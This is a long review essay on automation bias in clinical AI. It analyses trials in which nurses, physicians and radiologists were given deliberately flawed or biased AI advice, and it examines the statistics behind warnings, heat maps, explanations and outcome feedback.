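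Adding annotations to a prediction made no significant difference, even when the highlighted data did not support the prediction. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which Rayo told Ohio State University "roundly overwhelmed" any effect of the annotations. A plainer display of the percentage might have given the annotations more influence, but the study did not vary the bar.

Annotations without a prediction had similar but weaker effects, both helpful and harmful. They could mislead people even without offering a conclusion, unlike the synthesis in the trauma experiment, which contained no errors. The weaker effects fit the aviation pattern, where interpreting less for the user reduced both the benefit and the harm.

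Further analyses suggest that participants could not reliably tell right predictions from wrong ones, and that the predictions changed how they assessed the patient in the first place. The researchers do not attribute the errors to laziness. The most troubling errors came in routine cases. The algorithm performed poorly on some patients whom unaided participants had judged easily, and participants who saw its misleading predictions lost that advantage. The algorithm and the participants had complementary strengths in principle, but participants did not know when to trust their own judgment.

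Most participants were undergraduates, and the 12 licensed nurses were too few to show whether long experience would have helped. AI Frontiers reports more generally that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI tools reliably predicts who will recover from an AI system's mistakes. As in the trauma experiment, all participants judged the same few patients. There were ten here, and only some of them can have had the most misleading predictions.

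### Averages and the worst cases

The Ohio researchers call their method *joint activity testing*. They arrange cases by how good the AI system's output is, rather than sorting advice into right and wrong, and measure people's performance at each level. For a patient about to collapse, a predicted risk of 90% is very helpful, 50% is not much use and 5% is dangerous. Morey and Rayo, in *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, say that the method should help researchers anticipate how people and machines will handle untested situations. Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025) gives two minimum requirements that follow from the method: testing people and AI together, and including cases in which the AI performs badly.

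Averaging over all the cases loses this information. The midpoints of the published ranges are a 60% gain when the advice is very right and a 108% loss when it is very misleading. A system that was very right for 90% of patients and very misleading for the rest would produce an average gain of about 43% (0.90 × 60 − 0.10 × 108). A system that was very misleading for one patient in three, and very right for the others, would still produce an average gain of 4%. A hospital that looked only at these averages would conclude that both systems helped.

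The effect on decisions could be worse than the average rating suggests. In the earlier example, nurses rate emergencies at 7 and other patients at 4. If they call a doctor whenever their concern reaches 6, they always decide correctly without AI. A very good prediction raises their rating of an emergency to 8.8 or lowers their rating of a stable patient to 2.2, which changes no decisions. A very misleading one lowers an emergency to about 3.8, so they don't call a doctor, or raises a stable patient to about 7.2, so they call one unnecessarily. With a system that is right 90% of the time, the average rating improves by 43% while the share of correct decisions falls from 100% to 90%. Real patients are more varied, and correct predictions would correct some wrong decisions near the threshold, but ratings can still improve on average while decisions get worse.

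The sepsis model that Sivaraman and colleagues tested shows the same problem in its own accuracy. They used the records of 6,928 patients to estimate whether its recommendations were associated with better outcomes than the original clinicians' treatment, on a scale that combines survival and changes in the severity of illness. The model's estimated score was 2.97 points higher than the clinicians' overall, but 2.98 points lower for patients with abnormal results in several organ systems. The uncertainty range for the second estimate includes no difference, but the model's performance relative to clinicians was significantly worse for these patients than for the others.

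Those may also be the patients doctors most want help with. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, five clinicians responding to a sepsis scenario were sceptical of AI for routine first steps but more open to it for harder decisions, such as choosing a vasopressor. Five people are too few to establish a general preference, but if other clinicians share it, they will consult a system most often in the cases where it is least reliable.

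Graded testing, like an experiment with planted errors, does not show how often each kind of case occurs in a hospital. The harm from bad advice also depends on which patients it affects. Without bad advice, participants in Ohio would have judged the routine patients correctly. In the complex sepsis decisions, unaided physicians missed the best treatments more than half the time, so there were fewer correct decisions for bad advice to change.

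### Comparing the two studies and applying them to emergencies

| | London | Ohio |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 38 intensive-care physicians | 450 nursing students and 12 nurses |
| What the AI system gave | Drug doses | A predicted risk, annotations or both |
| When participants saw it | After choosing their own doses | While judging the patient |
| How it went wrong | Extreme doses | Predictions that were misleading to different degrees |
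| Main measures | Changes in dose, and whether the physician would stop the advice | Concern for the patient |

The London design measures how far advice changes a decision that a physician has already made. Because each physician gave doses before and after seeing the advice, the researchers could separate its effect from large differences in personal practice. But having to commit to a dose first may also have protected the physicians from misleading advice, as it may have protected the trauma clinicians who answered early. In the Ohio design, the prediction could shape participants' view of the patient before they had formed one, an influence the London design would miss. The Ohio participants gave ratings rather than choosing treatments, so the study does not show what they would have done next.

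After every recommendation, a researcher also asked the London physicians whether they would stop it from reaching the patient. Few clinicians are asked this in practice, and the question strongly hints that the recommendation might be dangerous. The Ohio participants rated the patient, not the AI system. Because the studies differ in so many ways, nobody can say how much of the contrast comes from the physicians' training, the obvious errors, the timing or the question.

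In emergency care, the London result is most relevant to advice about doses. Emergency physicians also give fluids and vasopressors to patients with sepsis and should notice an absurd dose, though they would often have less information and less time. The London physicians were under no time pressure, and those in the eye-tracking group spent an average of 5.4 minutes on each patient. The 83% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often a trauma team would reject a plausible but wrong recommendation to operate.

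The Ohio result applies more closely to triage nurses and nurses watching patients who are waiting for a bed, who also have to decide whom to worry about, often from vital signs and a few test results. Most have more experience than the students, so the size of the loss may be different for them. The risk probably still applies, particularly if the screen shows a prediction before the nurse has looked at the patient. The result is much weaker evidence about treatment decisions, because a nurse who is wrongly reassured may never call the doctor who would choose the treatment.

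## Chatbot advice with planted errors, and a warning meant to reduce the harm

The London physicians had to choose a dose before they saw any advice, and a researcher then asked whether they would stop it. At work, doctors can open a chatbot whenever they like, and nobody asks them whether its answer is safe. Two randomized trials led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, a computer scientist at the Lahore University of Management Sciences in Pakistan, came closer to those conditions. Physicians diagnosed six written cases and could read or ignore a chatbot's recommendation for each. Neither trial was specifically about emergency care.

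### Six cases and a heavily weighted answer

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes the first trial, which ran from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output. The researchers randomly gave 22 of them access to unaltered recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The other 22 could see recommendations with planted errors in three of the six cases. Everyone had 75 minutes and could also use ordinary reference sources.

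The errors were subtle but clinically significant, and the researchers thought a trained doctor should be able to spot them. They call the control group's advice error-free, which means only that they added no errors to it.

Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each one came from. MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registration, gives the points for each case.

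| Part of the answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Three leading diagnoses | 1 for each plausible one |
| Findings for and against each diagnosis | 1 for each correct finding |
| Most likely diagnosis | 18 for the best answer, 9 for a reasonable one |
| Up to three next steps to evaluate the patient | 1 each, or 0.5 if partly correct |

If a physician lists one finding for and one against each diagnosis, the maximum score is 30 points, and the most likely diagnosis accounts for 60% of it. AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), the researchers' earlier plan, registered in April, gave the top diagnosis at most 2 points out of about 23, or 9%. The later weighting is defensible, since harm to the patient usually comes from a wrong final diagnosis. But the score was meant to cover the whole chain of reasoning, and it now mostly reflects the last step.

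### The cost of the errors

Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%, a difference of 11.6 percentage points. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points, with an interval from 8.3 to 19.7.

An adjusted difference is larger than a raw one when the group that did worse started with some advantage. Suppose the physicians with flawed advice were slightly more experienced and would have scored 2.4 points higher than the others on identical advice. The raw comparison would then understate the harm from the flawed advice by 2.4 points, and the adjustment would correct for this. A chance imbalance of this kind is the most likely explanation, because small ones are common between two groups of 22.

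Scores for the most likely diagnosis fell further, from 90.5% to 76.1%, and the adjusted difference was 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6). The scoring allowed half credit for a reasonable alternative, but the spread of scores suggests graders seldom gave it. If every physician finished every case, the control group named the best diagnosis in about 119 of 132 cases and the other group in about 100.

Based on these figures, flawed advice appears to have lowered scores on the 30-point version of the scale by about 14 points out of 100 for the top diagnosis and 7 for everything else. The April weighting would therefore have made the harm look smaller, with a raw gap of roughly 8 points instead of 11.6.

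Only three of the six cases contained errors, so averaging over all six dilutes the effect. If physicians in both groups did equally well with sound advice, the adjusted loss in the three flawed cases was about 28 points. The loss in those cases was smaller if noticing an error also led some physicians to reject sound advice.

About 70% of the participants in each group consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician, so physicians who received flawed advice do not seem to have stopped using it. The average loss also includes the 30% who did not consult it. If errors could harm only the physicians who read them, those physicians lost about 40 points per flawed case. This figure is rough because some participants may have consulted the chatbot for only a few of their cases.

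Few hospitals would use a system that was wrong half the time. If 10% of recommendations were wrong and each error did as much harm as in the trial, the average loss compared with error-free advice would be 2.8 points. The loss would be larger if physicians checked a more reliable system less often.

### The missing comparison with no AI

Both groups had chatbot advice, so the trial measures the effect of the planted errors. It cannot show whether physicians would have done better or worse with no AI, and so gives no value for *u* in the break-even formula. The talk abstract *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (Qazi, 2026) describes the 14-point drop as "relative to unassisted physicians", but the comparison group also had chatbot advice.

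An earlier trial by the same team did include a group without AI. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 physicians worked through up to six cases. Those who could use GPT-4o scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those with only conventional resources. The difference was 27.5 points after adjustment. Both groups took about the same time per case.

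The 42.6% can't serve as the missing baseline, because physicians using the same model scored 71.4% in the earlier trial and 84.9% in the later one. The later trial probably had easier cases or more generous scoring, and unaided physicians would then have scored well above 42.6% in it too. Physicians with flawed advice scored 73.3%, but the 30-point gap doesn't show that a chatbot that is wrong half the time is better than no chatbot, since unaided physicians in the same trial might also have scored above 73.3%.

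### Training as a safeguard

Participants in the first trial had 20 hours of training that taught them to recognize when a language model is wrong, but their accuracy still fell when it gave them wrong advice. The trial cannot show whether the training reduced the harm, because no untrained physicians took part.

A comparison with the United States doesn't settle the matter either. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested doctors in family, internal and emergency medicine, who scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The much larger gain in Pakistan could be due to the course, but the Pakistani physicians also started from a much lower score, which left more room to improve. GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the trained physicians who used it, so they evidently rejected or missed much of its correct advice. They did outperform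 the model in 31% of cases, and LUMS, the Lahore university, reports that the model seemed to have missed red flags or context in those cases.

Long experience seems to protect clinicians only partly from wrong AI advice. Sánchez describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. To find out what a training course adds, researchers would have to randomize physicians to training or no training and give both groups the same mixture of good and bad advice.

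### A traffic light beside the advice

The Lahore team instead tried to warn physicians as they read the advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. This time every physician received planted errors, in three of the recommendations. Half were assigned to see the recommendations alone, and the other half also received a *nudge*, a design feature that steers people without restricting their choices.

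The nudge showed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test questions at the top of the panel, as a reminder that the model makes mistakes. Below that, it gave each recommendation a numerical rating and a red, orange or green light. According to the trial's registration, which ClinicalTrials.Veeva reproduces under the same title, the researchers planned to set the colour by asking three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) how confident they were in the recommendation and taking the mean. The light would be red if the mean was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

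The examples below are invented and assume a benchmark accuracy of 85%.

| Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.1 | Mean | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 40% | 70% | Red |
| 100% | 100% | 60% | 87% | Orange |
| 100% | 100% | 99% | 99.7% | Orange |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | Green |

The second and third rows get the same colour, although one model's confidence is very low in the second and no model's is low in the third. Averaging lets two high confidence scores outweigh a low one, even when the low one is justified. The rule also compares confidence with benchmark accuracy, which is a different measure. Benchmark accuracy is the share of questions a model answered correctly, while confidence is a number the model produces about a single answer. The two match only if recommendations rated at 85% are right about 85% of the time.

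Physicians who received the nudge scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with an interval from 1.4 to 13.9. If the planted errors lowered scores as much as they did in the first trial, the nudge recovered roughly half of the loss. The trial did not test the nudge's two parts separately, so either one could have produced the benefit. The benchmark figure would have misled physicians who took it literally, because only half of the recommendations they saw were sound.

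Qazi and colleagues report the nudge's effect as a single average, a gain of 7.6 points across cases with right and wrong advice. Its value in practice depends on how that gain divides between the two. Half the advice in the trial was wrong, so if the nudge made no difference when the advice was right, it raised scores by 15.2 points when the advice was wrong. At an error rate of 10%, the average gain would then be only 1.5 points. If the warnings also made physicians doubt good advice and lowered their scores by 2 points in those cases, the gain with wrong advice must have been 17.2 points. At a 10% error rate, the gains and losses would then cancel out (0.10 × 17.2 − 0.90 × 2 ≈ 0). A trial in which half the advice is wrong can therefore show a benefit from a warning that would not help in a hospital where only 10% of the advice is wrong.

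### When the light is wrong

A rating can fail by flagging good advice, which encourages under-reliance, or by failing to flag bad advice, which may be worse than no rating at all. Suppose, with invented numbers, that physicians reject half of all wrong recommendations when there is no light. They reject 80% of those with a red light, but only 30% of those without one, because they take its absence as reassurance. If the light turns red for a fraction *s* of wrong recommendations, physicians reject

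0.80 × s + 0.30 × (1 − s)

of them. This exceeds one half only when *s* is above 0.40. A light that catches 30% of the errors would leave these physicians worse at rejecting bad advice than they were without it.

Planted errors probably make the light look better than it would be in use. The researchers created the errors by altering GPT-5.1's recommendations, and a capable model rating the altered text has a fair chance of noticing them. But GPT-5.1 was one of the three raters, and a model that has misread a case is likely to misread it again when it rates its own answer. The other two may share the error if all three learned from similar texts. The light would then be least dependable on GPT-5.1's own mistakes, which matter most in practice.

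A study in dermatology, outside emergency care, shows how physicians respond to misleading reassurance. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) had 46 physicians answer written questions, then showed them a language model's answer with the sources it cited. The physicians judged whether the sources supported the answer and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

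| | No source seemed to support the advice | At least one source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right, physician at first wrong: adopted the advice | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| Advice wrong, physician at first right: kept own answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

The cue that helped physicians accept good advice was also associated with abandoning correct answers. The numbers in the bottom row are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the support at random. Physicians who already found the wrong answer convincing may have been more likely to see support for it in the sources. Even so, a false green light could plausibly have a similar effect, and it would take less effort to believe than a cited article.

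### A diagnostic aid for emergency clinicians in Korea

A Korean trial is closer to emergency care and does include a group without AI. Ahn, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of an Evidence-Based Large Language Model (LLM) Diagnostic Decision Support System*, recruited 118 residents and specialists in emergency, internal and family medicine who had all worked in an emergency department within the previous three years. They randomly assigned participants to receive AI suggestions with a rationale, AI suggestions without one, or no AI support.

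Each participant read three vignettes about patients with sudden worsening of chronic kidney disease, chronic lung disease or Crohn's disease (a bowel inflammation), and listed three main diagnoses and three alternatives for each patient. Emergency medicine faculty rated how appropriate these were from 1 to 5. The average rating was 4.07 with AI and 3.99 without it (p = 0.046), a very small effect (standardized effect size 0.098). Participants who saw the AI suggestions agreed with them more often, but this hardly improved their diagnoses.

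Even this small gain is doubtful. The published margins of error are about as wide as they would be if all of the roughly 1,900 ratings were independent. But three reviewers rated each of 631 diagnoses, and all the diagnoses came from 118 people. Reviewers tend to agree about the same diagnosis, and the researchers had dropped 34 diagnoses on which reviewers disagreed. An analysis that accounted for this would probably not find a significant difference.

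The setting also favoured the system. The researchers chose the three conditions from those for which it had clinical criteria, and four faculty members judged nearly all of its suggestions to be either supported by guidelines or clinically valid. In terms of the formula, the trial compares *c* with *u* and does not measure *w*. Clinicians scored close to 4 out of 5 without help, which left little room for good advice to improve their scores. Two of the researchers, including Park, are affiliated with AVOMD, the company behind the system, and company policy kept the system's technical details secret.

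### From a written diagnosis to emergency treatment

Vignettes like those used in Lahore give the patient's complaint, history, examination findings and first laboratory results at the start, whereas an emergency team receives them in pieces. The Lahore physicians also had an average of 12.5 minutes per case. A trauma team, which makes a critical decision every 72 seconds, would make about ten in that time.

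The scoring also leaves out treatment. The next steps that earned points were further evaluations of the patient, and they made up only about a tenth of the total. A wrong diagnosis does not always lead to wrong treatment. A doctor who mistakes a torn spleen for a torn liver will still give blood and call a surgeon. But a doctor who mistakes a tear in the aorta, the body's main artery, for a heart attack may give a drug that makes the bleeding fatal. Both mistakes can receive the same diagnostic score. Written cases also don't show how the patient responds to treatment, so doctors can't notice, for example, that blood pressure keeps falling and reconsider the diagnosis, as they might with a real patient.

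A few experiments have examined physicians' treatment decisions instead. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* describes a randomized trial in which 92 physicians, including emergency physicians, weighed tests, treatments and risks in five cases as information was revealed in steps. NEJM Clinician reports that participants with GPT-4 scored significantly better than those with conventional resources alone.

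*A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* is about stroke, where doctors must quickly decide how to restore blood flow to the brain. With language-model support, the share of correct treatment decisions rose from 66.7% to 83.3% among junior specialists and from 60.0% to 84.6% among non-specialists. The adjusted odds ratio for all physicians was 2.86 (2.27 to 3.60), but expert specialists showed no clear gain. These results suggest that advice on emergency treatment can help the doctors who know least about the condition, though they also have the least knowledge to draw on when the advice is wrong.

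Time pressure could make a wrong recommendation more harmful even if clinicians accept it no more often. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made 560 AI-supported estimates of the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples. They reversed a correct judgment to agree with wrong advice in about 7% of these estimates, with or without time pressure, but their estimates were less accurate when they were hurried. A pathologist's estimate has no immediate effect on a patient, whereas an emergency doctor may have only minutes to notice and correct a large dosing error.

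## Explanations and outcome feedback as checks on wrong advice

The warning light in the Lahore trial signalled to physicians that a recommendation might be wrong, but not what was wrong with it. Clinicians might be able to work that out if they could see the reasons for the advice or learn how patients fared afterwards. The FDA already has a criterion that clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation, but this protects patients only if clinicians notice when that basis is bad.

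### Heat maps on chest X-rays

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read vignettes about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was a cause. The setting was hospital medicine, but emergency doctors often face the same question, and each cause needs a different treatment.

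Each participant saw two cases with no AI support, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. The trial's registration, which MedPath reproduces as *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, gives the rules that defined the biases.

| Diagnosis | When the biased model always rated it highly likely |
|---|---|
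| Pneumonia | The patient was 80 or older |
| Heart failure | The patient had a body mass index of 30 or more |
| COPD | The researchers had applied a filter to the X-ray |

Each participant saw only one of these biases, and the predictions for the other two diagnoses still came from the standard model. Real models can learn similar biases from their training data. In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, says that if doctors have underdiagnosed heart failure in women, a model trained on their records may learn to associate being female with a lower risk.

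About half the participants also received an explanation with each prediction, a heat map that coloured the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the result. For one patient with pneumonia, the standard model's map coloured an area of the lung. Michael Sjoding, another of the researchers, told Axios that the biased model's maps coloured signs of age, such as bone density, or body fat for heart failure (*AI guardrails can fall short in health care*, 2023). A doctor who saw a pneumonia prediction based on the patient's bones had good reason to ignore it.

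| AI support | Diagnostic accuracy | Change from baseline in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 73.0% | – |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard model with heat map | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with heat map | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The heat maps recovered only 2.3 points of the loss, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. Jabbour and colleagues conclude that the explanations did not mitigate the harm. Given that interval, the maps could have recovered more than half of the loss or made it slightly worse. But participants with heat maps still did clearly worse than they had with no AI support, so the maps were not an adequate safeguard.

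The bias probably reduced accuracy on the affected diagnosis by more than these figures suggest, because the registered accuracy measure covers all three diagnoses and the model was biased about only one. The biased prediction would also have been right for some patients over 80, because they had pneumonia.

On the point estimates, the model would do more harm than good if its predictions were biased in more than about 20% of cases without heat maps (2.9 / 14.2) or 33% with them (4.4 / 13.5). The heat maps may therefore have been worth having even though they failed to alert clinicians to biased predictions, but the estimates are too uncertain to be sure.

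### Why the maps did not expose the bias

A heat map shows which part of an image influenced the model, but not why. To catch the pneumonia bias, a doctor had to notice the colour outside the lungs, recognize that the relevant feature was bone density, link that to age, and conclude that the model was using age as a substitute for signs of infection. The COPD bias may have been even harder to catch, because a filter can change the whole image, leaving no specific region to highlight.

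The bias was also hard to notice because it was a pattern across patients, and participants looked at one patient at a time. A single prediction of pneumonia in an 84-year-old seems plausible, since pneumonia is common at that age. It becomes suspicious when the model makes the same prediction for every 84-year-old, but each participant saw only three cases with biased predictions. Participants also had little reason to look for a pattern. According to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, 66.7% had not known that AI could be systematically biased by patient demographics.

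Some participants may not have studied the maps. The trial did not track where they looked, but in the London eye-tracking study, attention to explanations did not increase significantly when the advice was unsafe.

### Written reasons and hidden predictions

Later findings from research on images are broadly consistent with the 2023 trial. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a systematic review, rated only eight studies as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI system's predictions. It rose to 88.5% when the system also highlighted the areas that influenced its predictions, but this further increase was not statistically significant.

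Language models can give their reasons in words, which should be easier to check than a coloured patch. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 US radiologists diagnose 20 published cases without a time limit. One group had no AI support, and the others saw GPT-4's answer as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of its five leading diagnoses, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI and 7.2 points higher than those given only a diagnosis.

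Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists identify the model's errors. Their figures support this only when the reasoning is compared with the list of five diagnoses. When radiologists saw the list, they accepted the model's first choice in 63% to 80% of the cases in which it was wrong. They accepted a wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and about 28% of the time with little or no explanation, so the reasoning seems to have added little protection against wrong advice. Part of its advantage came from GPT-4 itself, which was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it did not. Radiologists also accepted correct diagnoses somewhat more often when they saw the reasoning. They accepted these diagnoses about as often when the reasoning was flawed (94%) as when it was sound (91%), so either they had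 reached the same diagnosis themselves or many were not checking the reasoning.

The timing of an explanation may matter more than its form. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025) tested several kinds of explanation with 153 primary care physicians and 623 lay people. MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that wrong AI assistance did not mislead the clinicians, whereas lay people trusted a language model's explanations whether they were right or wrong. But Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* adds that even physicians deferred more when they saw the recommendation first, especially when it came with a language model's explanation.

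Explanations may do novices more harm than good. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 111 medical students in which misleading explanations lowered accuracy, while correct ones brought no significant gain over having no explanation.

The Michigan team has since tried hiding wrong predictions instead of explaining them. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians nine cases of acute respiratory failure, the first three with no AI support. In the remaining six, one group saw every prediction. For the other group, the screen replaced the wrong predictions with a message that the model "defers to you" and still showed the patient's other predictions. The table covers only the diagnoses for which the system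 hid, or would have hidden, its prediction.

| Condition | Correct treatment decisions | Gave treatment when not needed | Withheld treatment when needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI support | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Wrong prediction shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Wrong prediction hidden | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the predictions eliminated the extra unnecessary treatment but not the extra undertreatment. The researchers suggest that some clinicians took a missing prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, although all of them had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. The predictions still on the screen may also have drawn their attention to other diagnoses. These omission errors may be more dangerous than unnecessary treatment when a patient urgently needs treatment.

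Undertreatment rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used decision support in practice and by 2 points among those who had, but the researchers did not test whether this difference was more than chance. Because everyone worked without AI first, tiredness could account for some of the decline in both groups. The researchers also used the patients' true diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, whereas a hospital's system would have to detect its own errors without knowing the diagnosis.

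### Sixty patients with meaningless labels

Outcomes could reveal errors that explanations do not, because patients should recover less often than predicted if the advice is wrong. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether physicians would learn from such outcomes. They recruited participants through an online survey platform and analysed data from 223 people who said they were doctors, 105 in the first experiment and 118 in the second. General medicine was the most common specialty in both.

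The physicians imagined treating a rare disease with a drug still under development. On each trial, the screen showed one patient whom an AI system had labelled as either highly sensitive or not very sensitive to the drug. The physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The 60 patients, 30 with each label, appeared in random order, and the physicians knew only the label for each one.

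The labels were meaningless, because a patient's chance of recovery depended only on whether the drug worked and whether the physician gave it. After the last patient, the physicians rated how effective the drug was for each group, from 0 (completely ineffective) to 100 (completely effective). The researchers defined the correct rating as

recovery rate with the drug − recovery rate without it

A rating above this value counted as an overestimate. The two experiments differed mainly in how many untreated patients recovered.

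| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| Correct effectiveness rating | 50 | 0 |
| High-sensitivity patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
| Low-sensitivity patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Average rating for high-sensitivity patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Average rating for low-sensitivity patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |

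In the first experiment the drug worked, and the label led physicians to withhold it from about 13 of the 30 low-sensitivity patients. Treating those 13 as well would have produced six or seven more recoveries. In the second experiment the drug did not work, yet physicians rated it moderately effective even for the patients it was supposed to help least.

Every participant saw wrong labels, so the gap between the two ratings shows the labels' influence, but not how much of the general belief in a useless drug was due to the AI system. Even without AI, people tend to make this mistake when most patients recover anyway, and it is hard to correct. In *Instructing participants about the random assignment of patients*, a study with volunteers, telling people that treatment had been assigned at random did not weaken their false belief.

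In the first experiment, neither physicians' general attitudes to AI nor how reliable they thought this system was clearly affected how often they gave the drug. Vinas and colleagues had expected physicians who trusted AI more to follow the labels more closely. A hospital probably could not identify the staff most at risk of following bad advice by surveying them about trust.

### How following advice distorts the evidence

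The average physician in the first experiment treated about 27 high-sensitivity patients and 17 low-sensitivity ones. At the programmed recovery rates, that physician would see roughly the following.

| Label | Recovered after treatment | Recovered without treatment | Total recoveries out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High sensitivity | 19 of 27 | 1 of 3 | 19 to 20 |
| Low sensitivity | 12 of 17 | 3 of 13 | 14 to 15 |

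High-sensitivity patients recover more often only because the physician believed the label and gave more of them the drug. Their higher recovery rate makes the label look right, but a physician who compared the treated patients in each group would find that about 70% recovered in both.

In the second experiment, the total number of recoveries did not depend on treatment, so that total could not mislead anyone in this way. But the average physician would have seen about 16 high-sensitivity patients and 8 low-sensitivity patients recover after taking the drug. Anyone who counted these recoveries would conclude that the drug worked better for high-sensitivity patients.

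The ratings suggest that many physicians did something similar. They gave the high-sensitivity group almost the same rating in both experiments, 69.5 and 67.6, although the drug was effective in one and useless in the other. Both ratings are close to 70%, the recovery rate among treated patients, as if the physicians had given little weight to the untreated patients. Some participants may have thought "effective" referred only to how often treated patients recovered. If so, they misunderstood the question and did not necessarily hold a false belief about the drug.

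Following the advice also left physicians with too few untreated patients for comparison. In the second experiment, the average physician left only six or seven high-sensitivity patients untreated. Even if the treated and untreated patients recovered at identical rates, the margin of error on the difference would be about 40 percentage points either way, too wide to rule out a useful drug. Sixty patients therefore gave any individual physician only weak evidence. However, chance errors should largely cancel out across 118 physicians, and their average rating was far from zero.

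Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the system may have been reasonable when the disease was unfamiliar and the physicians knew nothing about how the system worked. Emergency doctors know far more about bleeding than these physicians knew about the invented syndrome, but they get much less feedback.

### What the checks would need at the bedside

An explanation is useful in an emergency only if a clinician can read it in seconds. The step-by-step reasoning in the radiology trial averaged 189 words, which takes about 45 seconds to read at 250 words a minute. That is more than half of the 72 seconds between critical decisions in a trauma resuscitation. In Sivaraman and colleagues' study, critical care physicians took a median of 106 seconds to decide on an entire case, and one commented that more detailed information "may decrease efficiency". *AI interventions as hypothesis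 cues*, a 2026 article, argues that under time pressure explanations can also anchor people to the model's account of a problem and make its errors harder to detect.

The explanation must also point to something the team can check on the spot. For example, "Transfusion advised because systolic pressure is 86" lets a nurse recheck the cuff, while a statement that the patient resembles others who needed blood gives the nurse nothing to check.

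Finally, explanations of wrong advice have to look different from explanations of right advice. A senior doctor interviewed for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* said that a plausible explanation would make them rethink their own view, which helps only if wrong advice tends to come with implausible explanations. Even then, right advice can also look suspicious. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time, and its explanations look suspicious for 60% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. In 100 cases, a team that rejected all the suspicious-looking advice would reject 6 wrong recommendations and 9 right ones. A suspicious explanation therefore has to prompt a quick check of the patient rather than outright rejection of the advice.

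Outcome feedback is harder to use at the bedside. If a patient's blood pressure rises after a transfusion, the team still doesn't know what would have happened without it. Comparing treated patients with untreated ones can also mislead, because the sickest patients are the most likely to receive blood and the most likely to die. Good advice could then look harmful, the reverse of the illusion in the experiments. Decisions where advice matters most are also rare. The search of five years of records at Children's National found only 28 borderline resuscitations, fewer than six a year for the whole hospital.

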